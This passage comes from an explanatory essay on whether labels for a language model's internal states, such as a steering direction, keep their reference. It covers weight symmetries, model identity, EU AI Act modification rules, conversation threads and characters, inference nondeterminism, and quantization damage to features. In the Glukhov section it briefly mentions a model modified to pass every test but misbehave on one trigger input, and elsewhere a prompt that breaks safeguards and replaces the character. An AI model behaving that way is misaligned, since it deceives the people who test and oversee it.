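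Enbrainment is also hard to measure. It comes in degrees, whereas we usually want a definite answer about whether a device runs a program. Its degree depends on how finely we divide the algorithm into parts, and Shiller concedes that it could be "partly a matter of taste" which parts of a brain's activity count as cognitive. The practical consequence for the German direction is limited, because researchers use the phrase for a pattern in the numbers that the circuits compute, and those numbers can be the same whichever circuits compute them. If the phrase instead named a particular set of circuits, it would often have no stable referent on a server.

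### Computations tied to one machine

Some computations may be impossible to move to different hardware. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described learning procedures that would exploit the peculiarities of a single device, such as irregular, unmapped connections. The weights such a device learned would be useless on any other. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because people can run the same weights on another machine.

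Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, makes the distinction more precise. Every ordinary chip has an instruction set, a list of the basic operations that it can perform. A computation is immortal if it consists of basic operations from some such list, which a whole class of hardware can carry out. Any other computation is mortal. Kleiner then argues as follows:

1. If consciousness is a computation, there is a computation that every creature capable of feeling pain can carry out.
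2. Some animals can feel pain, but nobody can program them, because they cannot carry out the instruction set of any chip.
3. Anything that can carry out a program can also carry out the basic operations of which the program consists.
4. The computation in question is therefore not a program, and since every immortal computation can be written as a program, it is mortal.

The third step is doubtful. A mechanical adding machine cannot carry out the instruction set of any chip, yet it seems to run the same algorithm for addition as an electronic one. If Kleiner is right, the two machines perform different computations. On this view, one program could also perform different computations on two chips with different instruction sets, since it would consist of different basic operations on each. Computations can be counted this way, but doing so gives up Putnam's original idea that very different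 machines can be in the same computational state.

All current AI is immortal computation, which Kleiner takes as an initial reason to doubt that it is conscious. However, nobody has yet given a positive definition of mortal computation, and he allows that ordinary computers might be able to realise it. On one reading of Hinton, a mortal computation is just an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows.

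Hinton's idea does not depend on Kleiner's argument about consciousness, and it would change how names for internal states work. Today a company can copy a laboratory's weights and its German direction to a new machine and test whether the direction still has its effect. With mortal hardware, the same numbers would do something different on the second machine, or nothing useful. The laboratory could share its procedure for finding a German direction, but each device would have to learn its own weights, and researchers would have to look for the direction again on each.

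## Theoretical arguments about when two AI systems are the same

When a company copies a laboratory's weights onto an ordinary server, both organisations talk about "the model's internal state" as though there were one model. The phrase has a definite meaning only if they agree on what counts as the same model. "The same model" could mean the same file of weights, the same behaviour or the same product, and one of these can stay the same while another changes.

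### Swapping two hidden units

Even in a very small network, a label for one part can come to refer to something different while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, a network with two hidden units can take a number x and compute f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Hidden unit 1 computes relu(x), hidden unit 2 computes relu(−x), and the output layer multiplies these by 2 and 3 respectively. If an engineer swaps the two units along with their weights, the network still computes f, but "hidden unit 1" now refers to the unit that computes relu(−x).

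| Input | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The outputs agree for every x because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. But "hidden unit 1" now picks out a unit that responds to negative inputs instead of one that responds to positive inputs. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and an engineer can reorder each layer of a deep network separately.

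The weights can also change without a swap. Since 2·relu(x) equals 0.4·relu(5x), the engineer could multiply a unit's incoming weight by five and divide its outgoing weight by five. The unit's value would be five times as large, but the output would stay the same.

### Rotating the activations

Directions have a similar problem. If a layer's activation is (3, 4) and the next part of the network applies the weights (2, 1) to it, the result is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. Rotating both lists by a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), makes the activation (−4, 3) and the weights (−1, 2). The result is still 4 + 6 = 10.

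This works for every rotation R because rotations preserve dot products: (Rw)·(Ra) = w·a. An engineer can therefore rotate everything that writes to or reads from the space without changing the output. Infinitely many rotations are possible, and each gives different numbers for the same activation.

A steering vector has to rotate too. In the original network, adding the vector (1, 0) to the activation raises the result from 10 to 12. In the rotated network, adding the same vector lowers it from 10 to 9, and the vector with the original effect is now (0, 1). If the laboratory published "the German direction" as a bare list of numbers, and the company had rotated its copy of the network, the company could add those numbers and get something other than German.

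Some parts of a network can't be rotated without changing its output. When x is 4, the small network applies relu to the pair (4, −4) and gets (4, 0), so the output is 8. If the engineer rotates the pair by a quarter turn before relu and rotates it back afterwards, the output becomes −4. Relu acts on each coordinate separately, so applying it along most other axes gives a different result. Individual units in such a layer are therefore less arbitrary than coordinates in a space where the network only takes dot products.

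### Glukhov's argument

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, uses symmetries like these to argue for treating a model's identity as a convention rather than a property. Glukhov also argues from behaviour. As with Kripke's calculator, a finite set of tests can prove that two models behave differently but not that they behave alike. Glukhov adds that this is a practical concern for security, because someone could modify a model so that it passes every test but misbehaves on one particular input.

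If behaviour cannot settle whether two models are the same, Glukhov argues, comparing their weights has a problem too. Many different sets of weights produce each behaviour, so identifying a model with one set means picking one of many possible sets. He makes an exception for the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations, which engineers specify explicitly and can compare. A third option is to identify a model by the process that produced it, but then someone has to specify when two training runs count as producing the same model.

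Glukhov thinks engineers can keep comparing models, but he asks them to specify the equivalence relation they are using, which is the rule that sorts models into groups that count as the same. Anyone who relies on internal structure also has to supply what he calls a gauge fix, a choice that settles which internal differences to ignore. For the small network, an engineer could scale each unit so that its incoming weight is 1 or −1, and then number the units from the smallest outgoing weight to the largest. "Hidden unit 1" would then mean the unit that computes relu(x), whatever order the file lists the units in.

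Since a gauge fix is possible, the symmetries seem to be a problem more for labels than for the things labelled. French maps once measured longitude from Paris and British maps from Greenwich, so they gave different longitudes for the same mountain. Similarly, the small network has a unit that responds to positive inputs both before and after the swap, and an engineer can follow it from the first position to the second. "Hidden unit 1" is a poor name for that unit because it refers to whichever unit comes first.

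The same is true of directions. A rotation changes a vector's coordinates but not its length, its angle to other directions or its effect on the output. Researchers who name a direction care about these properties, which describe the vector in relation to the rest of the network. If a laboratory publishes a direction along with the weights it belongs to, others have enough information to find it in any rotated copy.

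Glukhov's argument is stronger when two networks are not rearrangements of each other. He cites a 2018 study that found that networks trained separately on the same task can have substantially different internal representations, even when they perform about equally well. In general, no swap or rotation will turn one such network into the other, so choosing better coordinates will not settle how similar two directions must be to share a name.

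### Exact copies

The argument mostly does not apply to an exact copy of the weights. The copy's units are in the same order and its directions have the same coordinates, so nobody needs a gauge fix to compare it with the original. Two machines that do the same arithmetic with the same weights must also produce the same output for any given input, so nobody has to test the copy on every input. Engineers can compare the weights directly, just as they compare code to be certain that two ordinary programs always agree.

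The table shows what happens to the laboratory's German direction in four kinds of copy. The second column excludes the small rounding differences that come from adding numbers in a different order.

| Company's copy | Same function? | What happens to the laboratory's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | Yes | It has the same coordinates and the same effect |
| Copy with units reordered or activations rotated | Yes | It has the same effect after the same reordering or rotation |
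| Copy with rounded weights | Nearly | Someone has to test whether its effect survives |
| New model trained from a different random start | Similar at best | Researchers have to search for a new direction |

"The same weights" is still an equivalence relation, so Glukhov could rightly say that the engineer has chosen one, but the choice is easy to state and anyone can check it. The engineer also has to decide whether to count copies or what they are copies of, just as a library with two copies of *Middlemarch* has two books but one novel. "The German direction" is more like the novel, since both copies can contain it, while "the activation at this moment" belongs to a single copy, more like a coffee stain on one of the books.

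### Identity by function

For many purposes people do not care whether two systems have the same weights. A hospital wants to know whether its diagnostic tool is still the one it tested, and it may not mind if the supplier has replaced the network inside. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* develops a criterion for such cases from the work of the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas on artefacts. Two AI systems are the same at a given time if and only if they meet three conditions:

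- They have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial records.
- They have the same trustworthiness profile, which is the set of commitments they must meet, such as accuracy above 90% or a limit on false alarms for each group of people.
- They have the same trustworthiness level, which is a single score for how well they meet those commitments.

The same conditions determine whether a system at one time is still the same system at a later time. The paper's simplest scoring rule gives a system a level of 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%.

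Broad levels avoid a problem that also affects Glukhov's suggestion that a retrained or quantized model can be the same "under behavioral tolerances". Suppose two models count as the same if their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. A model at 90.0% is then the same as one at 90.8%, which is the same as one at 91.6%, but the first is not the same as the last. Sameness has to carry over from one pair to the next, and a tolerance of this kind does not, so it is not an equivalence relation. Levels, however, put 89.9% and 90.0% in different groups and 90% and 100% in the same one.

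Under this criterion, very different machines can be the same system. In one of the paper's examples, two parcel-sorting machines use different neural networks but meet their commitments equally well overall, so they are the same sorting system. The managers who pay for them find this hard to accept. If the criterion is right, "the sorting system's internal state" doesn't refer to a single thing, since the two networks need not share any direction.

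This criterion can also count systems as different when they are the same inside. Suppose a hospital starts to see older patients, and the accuracy of its diagnostic tool drops from 92% to 85%, although the tool's weights and internal directions have not changed. The tool's level falls from 1 to 0.5, so by this criterion the system that the hospital bought has not persisted. Such a criterion can be sensible for deciding whether to trust a tool, but it gives the wrong result for deciding whether a name for an internal state still applies.

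### Modified systems in the EU AI Act

European law has a similar reason to judge systems by their purpose. The EU's 2024 AI Act treats systems for uses such as border control, education and law enforcement as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider shows in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, says that a system changed in this way should count as new and undergo a new assessment.

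Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that this amounts to a rule about identity over time and closely matches the function-based criterion. His example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many doctors think it needs a full reassessment. On Ferrario's account, it is probably no longer the same system, unless the provider had planned for these changes in the original commitments.

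Comparing weights can give the opposite answer to the legal rule about whether a system is still the same. A provider could change every weight through retraining planned in advance and still have the same system in law, even though the German direction might have disappeared. If the provider instead gave the system a new intended purpose and left the weights alone, Recital 128 would treat it as a new system, although the German direction would be easy to find.

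According to Ferrario, the Act has no comparable rule for deciding whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same. He imagines two airports buying face-recognition systems from one vendor. The systems use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities say speed makes no difference to people waiting in a queue anyway, while the vendor says it makes the faster system a different product. Ferrario's criterion settles the dispute only after someone has decided whether speed is among the commitments.

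The gap matters after an accident, when regulators have to decide whether a fault in one system is a reason to withdraw others. The internal criterion could help them, because two products with identical weights share any fault that comes from the weights, even if their names and stated purposes differ. A shared purpose is much weaker evidence of a shared fault if the weights are different.

### What has the state

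Even an exact copy of the weights does not have a current activation until a machine runs it. When someone says that "its German state is active", the pronoun has to refer to something that is running, and a busy service offers several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe four that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes, and others have proposed a fifth:

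- The model, meaning the abstract function that the architecture and weights define.
- A physical instance, meaning a particular piece of hardware that runs the model for some period.
- A virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread, meaning a series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other, even if the model changes along the way.
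- A character, such as the helpful assistant that a user seems to be talking to.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He attributes only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to it, which leaves open whether it has a genuine mind.

Chalmers argues by elimination. The model is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently across conversations. A physical instance does change, but a service may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California. One processor may also handle many users at once, so its behaviour is no more coherent than the model's. A virtual instance avoids both problems, but it may not last the whole conversation, because some services switch models mid-conversation, for instance from a standard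 model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers wants whatever the user is talking to to last as long as the conversation, so he prefers the thread.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum essay, recounts Chalmers's comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world maintain the cart, but a customer can put things in it and find them there later, and nobody calls it unreal because it has no fixed location. The comparison is a convincing argument that something as scattered as a thread can be real. It does not settle whether the thread is the right thing to have a mental state, since nobody attributes mental states to the cart.

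### Birch's objection

In a 2025 manuscript on AI consciousness, the philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the way users imagine, and he calls this impression the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Each step is a separate event, and a ten-exchange conversation might involve ten implementations of the model in ten data centres. The text of the conversation connects them. Birch compares this with a doctor who promises a patient the same doctor at every appointment, because each new doctor will receive a full transcript of the last visit. Nobody would accept that the transcript makes the new doctor the same person.

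The forum essay responds that distance alone proves nothing unless identity depends on continuing physical matter. Derek Parfit and others have held that it is psychological connections that matter, such as memories and intentions that carry over time. The essay also argues that the comparison with doctors is unfair, because two doctors have different brains and pasts, while two machines running the same weights on the same transcript have the same "brain" and the same entire history. In a fairer comparison, the second doctor's brain would be in exactly the same state as the first's, and both doctors would have identical memories.

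Birch had anticipated the appeal to psychological connections, and replied that a model's activations at one step do not determine its activations at the next, because the software picks each token partly at random. After the essay's author wrote to him, he added a footnote about the special case in which the software always picks the most likely token. But randomness is a weak objection even outside that case, because a person who tosses a coin to choose between a walk and a pizza is still the same person afterwards.

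Beckmann and Butlin argue that Birch overlooks much of what connects one step to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors in the KV cache for later steps to use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 channels from earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), and each channel carries 128 numbers. Some of the information they carry resembles an intention. For example, when Claude has to write a line that rhymes with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" becomes active before the line begins and influences the words that lead up to the rhyme.

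They also tested whether the stored vectors matter when the text stays the same. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and shifted the stored vectors for the model's own past words by about 15% along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment is small, but it shows that the text alone does not determine which identity the model adopts.

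This doesn't entirely answer Birch. When a conversation moves to another server, the stored vectors are usually discarded, and the new server rebuilds them by processing the transcript again. Birch is therefore right that only the text needs to be transferred. His conclusion that the internal states must then differ substantially is less well supported, because processing the same text with the same weights recreates nearly the same states, including the plan to end on "rabbit", with only slight rounding differences.

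A recreated state may or may not be the same state as the original. Beckmann and Butlin allow two readings, in which either each server has its own virtual instance, which begins by repeating its predecessor's history, or a single virtual instance has states that servers periodically reconstruct. The choice would matter for counting minds, but it makes little difference to the name of a direction, because the new activation lies in almost the same place relative to the same weights.

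A change of model is more serious because the new model cannot use the old model's stored vectors. It builds its own from the transcript, and it may plan to end the line on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two successive minds, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Their conclusion depends on identifying a mental state with a particular internal representation. Someone who identifies mental states by behaviour would look at whether the new model continues the conversation in the same way.

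### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026) take roughly that approach in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They think Birch looked for the character in the wrong place. In their view, it emerges in the conversation as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, rather than existing inside any model. If so, it doesn't matter how many machines take part.

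Keeling and Street borrow a standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail of what it is made of. In the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, a "glider" is a shape that moves across the screen. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who tracks every square. Similarly, Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the efficient way to predict it. Keeling and Street argue that characters plausibly have minds if this view of the mind is true, but they do not try to prove the view itself.

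Their main difficulty is that the standard seems to count too many things as having minds. Suppose Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons and her friend Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do by assuming that she wants, for example, order at court. But he can predict her just as well by thinking about what Roberta wants and how she imagines the Queen. Thinking about Roberta also works when she stops playing to argue about the rules, so Callum doesn't need to suppose that the Queen has a mind of her own.

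Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character differs from a role played by a person, because no single performer with a psychology of its own is behind the character. Several models may contribute to one character, and a model considered apart from its characters does not seem to have a coherent psychology. They also argue that the character is not just the user's invention, like Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

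The character's states also build on each other. If a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it may apologise at length when it slips again an hour later. Keeling and Street think this continuity survives a move to a duplicate of the model, and even to a somewhat different model that can sustain the character. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. But they accept that a character defined only by the instruction "You are a pirate" may be too thin to have a psychology, and that a prompt that breaks the model's safeguards may replace one character with another.

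Their argument that there is no Roberta is in tension with the rest of their view. One of their reasons for denying that a mind stands behind the character is that many instances and models may contribute to the conversation. Yet they hold that the character can have a continuous mind even so. If a mind can be spread over several machines, a mind of that sort could also be playing the character, and Chalmers's thread would be a candidate. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their other reason, that models seem to lack a coherent psychology of their own.

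Keeling and Street also disagree with Birch less than it seems. Birch is concerned about users who believe that a conscious companion is present, while Keeling and Street take no position on whether characters are conscious. He could accept that attributing beliefs to a character helps people predict it and still deny that a conscious companion is present. They disagree about whether being usefully predictable in this way is enough for a character to have a mind, which is a question about minds in general rather than about data centres.

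Beckmann and Butlin argue that models tend to settle into a few stable regions of activation space, each of which goes with a coherent personality. One proposal is that a mind is the part of a virtual instance that stays within one region, so a conversation gets a new mind when the personality changes. They admit that, awkwardly, the new mind would begin with access to all the old one's stored states. Another proposal is that a mind consists of whatever mechanisms in the model produce a given personality. On that view, every conversation with the standard assistant would be with the same mind, which would be replying to one person in German and another in French at the same moment.

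### One conversation on three machines

Suppose a user writes in English and asks for replies in German. Machine 1 handles the first message and machine 2 the second, both running the laboratory's model. The company then judges the third message easy and sends it to machine 3, which runs a smaller model with shorter lists of activations. Meanwhile, machine 1 is summarising a French contract for someone else.

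While machine 1 writes its reply, the activation at one layer of the laboratory's model lies 6 units along the German direction. Machine 2 rebuilds the stored vectors from the transcript and also gets almost exactly 6. For the French contract, the figure on machine 1 is 0. The measurement can't be made on machine 3, because the laboratory's vector has more numbers than the smaller model's activations. All three replies are in good German.

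| What "it" refers to | How many there are in this conversation | What "its state" refers to during the third reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Two | The smaller model's fixed weights, which have no current activation |
| The physical instance | Three | Everything machine 3 is computing, for all its users |
| The virtual instance | Two | The smaller model's activations for this conversation |
| The thread | One | The same activations, as the latest state of something that began on machine 1 |
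| The character | One, if the smaller model keeps it up | An intention to reply in German, which people attribute in order to predict the replies |

Whether the system's German state was active during the first reply depends on what counts as the system. The physical instance has two values for that state, 6 for one user and 0 for the other. The model has no value, because its weights only determine what the direction would do. The virtual instance and the thread both have a value of 6.

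They disagree about the third reply. On Chalmers's view, the thing that was in the German state is still there but no longer in the state the laboratory named, since the smaller model produces German by some other means. On Keeling and Street's view, the character still has the intention it had at the start, although no activation on machine 3 corresponds to the one on machine 1. So the bearer of a state can persist after the state has ended, which means that naming the bearer is not enough to identify the state.

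A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by replacing "its German state" with a longer phrase, such as "the position along the laboratory's vector, at this layer, while these weights process this conversation". The researcher can use that phrase for machines 1 and 2 without deciding which of them is the interlocutor. The phrase doesn't refer to anything on machine 3, which runs a smaller model, so the researcher needs to examine that model before describing its internal states.

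## Experiments that vary server load and numerical precision

Some digits of an activation can vary even when the weights, the layer and the conversation are specified. The number of other people using the server can change the last few digits, and rounding the weights to fewer bits changes more of them. Engineers have measured both effects, and their results give some idea of how consistently a name for an internal state refers to the same thing across deployments.

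### Why server load changes a sum

Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an extreme example in which a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many cores. If it adds their partial results in whatever order the cores finish, the answer can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab found that language models hardly ever add numbers this way when they generate text, although many engineers had blamed this randomness for the variation in the models' outputs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit.

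The main cause is the batch size. Suppose each request needs the sum of eight products, 1,000 followed by seven 4s, which is exactly 1,028. The chip has four cores and keeps three significant digits. If four requests arrive together, each core takes one request and adds its products from left to right. Every 4 is lost because 1,004 rounds to 1,000, so the answer is 1,000. If only one request arrives, the software gives each core two of the products so that no core sits idle. The cores produce 1,000, 8, 8 and 8, and adding these in turn gives 1,010, 1,020 and finally 1,030.

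Real software switches between methods like these according to the batch size, so a user's result depends on how many other people have sent requests. A server that received the same set of requests twice would give the same answers both times. But users can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which means that the software always picked the most likely token. The model still produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

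All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City". The researchers then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts generated with the new kernels were identical.

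LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a similar result with different serving software. In sets of 50 trials, a smaller Qwen model produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, which helps explain why companies don't always use it.

Tiny rounding differences can change the text a model generates because the two most likely tokens are sometimes almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results for a common 16-bit number format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to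 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Outputs from models that reason at length diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. Where they diverged, the probabilities of the top two tokens differed by a fraction of a percent.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU, because each type may add numbers differently. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of every sum on any chip. With these kernels, the main matrix calculations gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU. With an earlier method, when two chips disagreed, they typically differed on about 90% or more of the output numbers, but by at most about five millionths of the outputs' scale.

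The tests also produced a misleading result. The template for one Llama model inserted the current date into every prompt, so when tests ran past midnight, different GPUs received different prompts. This made up to 37.6% of the outputs seem to depend on the hardware. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have attributed the differences to the GPUs rather than to the changed context.

### Measuring the activations themselves

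Differences between texts are only indirect evidence about internal states. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) compared some of the model's internal vectors directly, along with the probabilities of possible next tokens. Cankaya fed the model the same tokens in every condition to keep the texts from diverging.

The results were identical to the last bit when the batch size, GPU model, software, number format and division of work between GPUs were fixed, even on different physical cards of the same model. The only randomness came from a few kernels for models with integer-quantized weights, which added numbers in whatever order the cores finished.

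Changing the number of requests in a batch usually altered the results for the first request, but changing the content of the other requests never did. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference while the model was processing the prompt. Major updates to the library of kernels shifted the internal vectors by 1–5% of their length. In Cankaya's rough ranking of the causes, numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the software for attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens) and then the GPU model. The effect of batch size was among the smallest.

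Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations of a small Qwen model on several types of GPU. So any machine that copies each rounding step will produce exactly the same numbers, whatever kind of chip it uses.

### Exact numbers and coarser descriptions

Server load changes where the current activation lies, but not the weights or the laboratory's German direction. For example, the activation for a given reply might lie 6.000 units along the German direction when the server handles one request and 6.003 units when it handles forty. A name for the exact activation, down to the last bit, would apply in only one of these cases, while the description "about 6 units along the German direction" fits both.

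Most names in interpretability are of this coarser kind, so small rounding differences give little reason to stop using them. A coarse description can still fail when a value is close to a threshold. For example, an alarm set to go off above 6.002 will go off at only one of the two batch sizes.

Load affects activations much more once it changes a token. In the Feynman experiment, every run processed the same text up to the 103rd token, so the activations should have been nearly the same. After that, some runs continued a sentence about Queens and others did not, so their activations could differ as much as those for any two different texts. Load can therefore change which states occur, even though the names for those states still refer to the same things.

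Server load also affects the result when a laboratory recomputes its direction, because the difference of means varies slightly with batch size. Batch-invariant kernels remove that variation on one type of GPU.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization changes the network itself, and outsiders can detect this from the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random seed. With 300 tokens or fewer, the method distinguished 4-bit quantization from harmless numerical noise with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen quantized case scores higher than a randomly chosen case with only harmless noise. Guessing would give 0.5.

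The simplest kind of quantization, called round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the closest value on an evenly spaced scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a 4-bit scale has steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. An 8-bit scale has steps of about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.3417.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested how this rounding affects features. A feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation using a few items from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active on words such as "often" and "sometimes", and another on percent signs. Duan used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on full-precision Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and kept the autoencoders unchanged while rounding the models' weights to between 8 and 4 bits.

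For each feature, Duan recorded how active it was on every token of a text, first in the full-precision model and then in the rounded one, and calculated the correlation between the two records. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion. For example, if a feature's activity on four tokens is 0, 0, 2 and 4 in the full-precision model and 0, 2, 2 and 3 in the rounded one, the feature has become active on the second token, and the correlation is about 0.76.

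Duan labeled a feature "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9, "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5. The test covered only features active on more than one token in a thousand. As a check, Duan compared a full-precision model with itself and got a correlation of 1.

| Bits per weight | Pythia features that survived | Change in Pythia's perplexity | Gemma features that survived | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
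|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Anyone who chose a precision by perplexity alone might have preferred the 7-bit model and assumed that its features were intact.

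Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits under both ways of measuring it and in each of five samples of text. But the full-precision model's perplexity was very high, at 459, and was still 46 when Duan let the model see more of the preceding text. A model that predicts a text this poorly may improve by accident when its weights are changed, so the result is weak evidence that 7-bit rounding helps. It is better evidence that perplexity and feature survival don't always change together.

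Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, similarly found that the accuracy of image classifiers was a poor guide to whether their explanations had changed. They estimated how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's answer. After 8-bit quantization, these estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals for DenseNet161, but only 0.23 for EfficientNet-B0, which still classified images well.

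### What the thresholds leave to convention

The proportion of features that survive depends heavily on the correlation threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan reports that 80% of features survive at a threshold of 0.80, 62% at 0.90, and 44% at 0.95. The correlations are the same in all three cases. A feature with a correlation of 0.87 counts as surviving only at the 0.80 threshold, and no further measurement of the model would show which threshold is right.

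Duan observes that researchers usually treat features as "stable referents", and that a feature with a correlation of 0.7 is "neither the original feature nor pure noise". Researchers must partly decide for themselves whether to keep using its old name, and might accept 0.7 for a rough survey of a model's topics but not for a safety alarm.

The choice of threshold matters less at the extremes. At 8 bits, nearly every feature in both models has a correlation above 0.9, so most of them would survive under any reasonable threshold. At 4 bits, more than half of Gemma's features have correlations below 0.5, and counting those as unchanged would be hard to justify.

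The choice of correlation as the measure also matters, because correlation ignores proportional changes in strength. If a feature's activity is 0, 0, 2 and 4 before rounding and 0, 0, 1 and 2 afterwards, the correlation is exactly 1, although the feature is only half as active. The feature has survived if its description refers to a pattern of activity, but perhaps not if it refers to a state strong enough to affect the output. The result also depends on the text, because a feature for legal citations could look stable on a text that contains few of them.

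Features with high peak activity are much more likely to survive rounding. On Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rounding disturbs every activation a little, and a strong signal stands out from the disturbance better than a weak one. The exact percentages may not carry over to commercial systems, since Duan simulated the simplest form of rounding and companies often use more careful methods.

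### Features and their dictionaries

A frozen autoencoder shows whether the original feature still behaves as it did. If the correlation is low, the rounded model may have lost the concept, or may now represent it along a slightly different direction that the frozen autoencoder misses. Training a new autoencoder on the rounded model seems like a natural way to find out which has happened.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) makes this comparison for pruning, which sets some weights to zero instead of rounding them all. Half the weights in the main parts of two models were removed. At one point in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the original autoencoder explained 87% of the variation in activations, compared with 88% for an autoencoder trained on the pruned model. At another point, the figures were 63% and 75%.

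The old dictionary therefore still works fairly well after pruning. This doesn't show that each feature still represents the same thing, because a dictionary can describe activations well overall even when many of its features have become less accurate. Gupte and colleagues leave quantization to future work.

Individual features are also hard to compare between an old and a new autoencoder, because two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other. Only 30% of features had a close match in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

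If researchers trained a new autoencoder on a quantized model and failed to find an old feature, they could not tell whether quantization had removed it or the new random seed had led to a different dictionary. They would first have to train several autoencoders on the original model, changing only the seed, to see how often the feature reappears.

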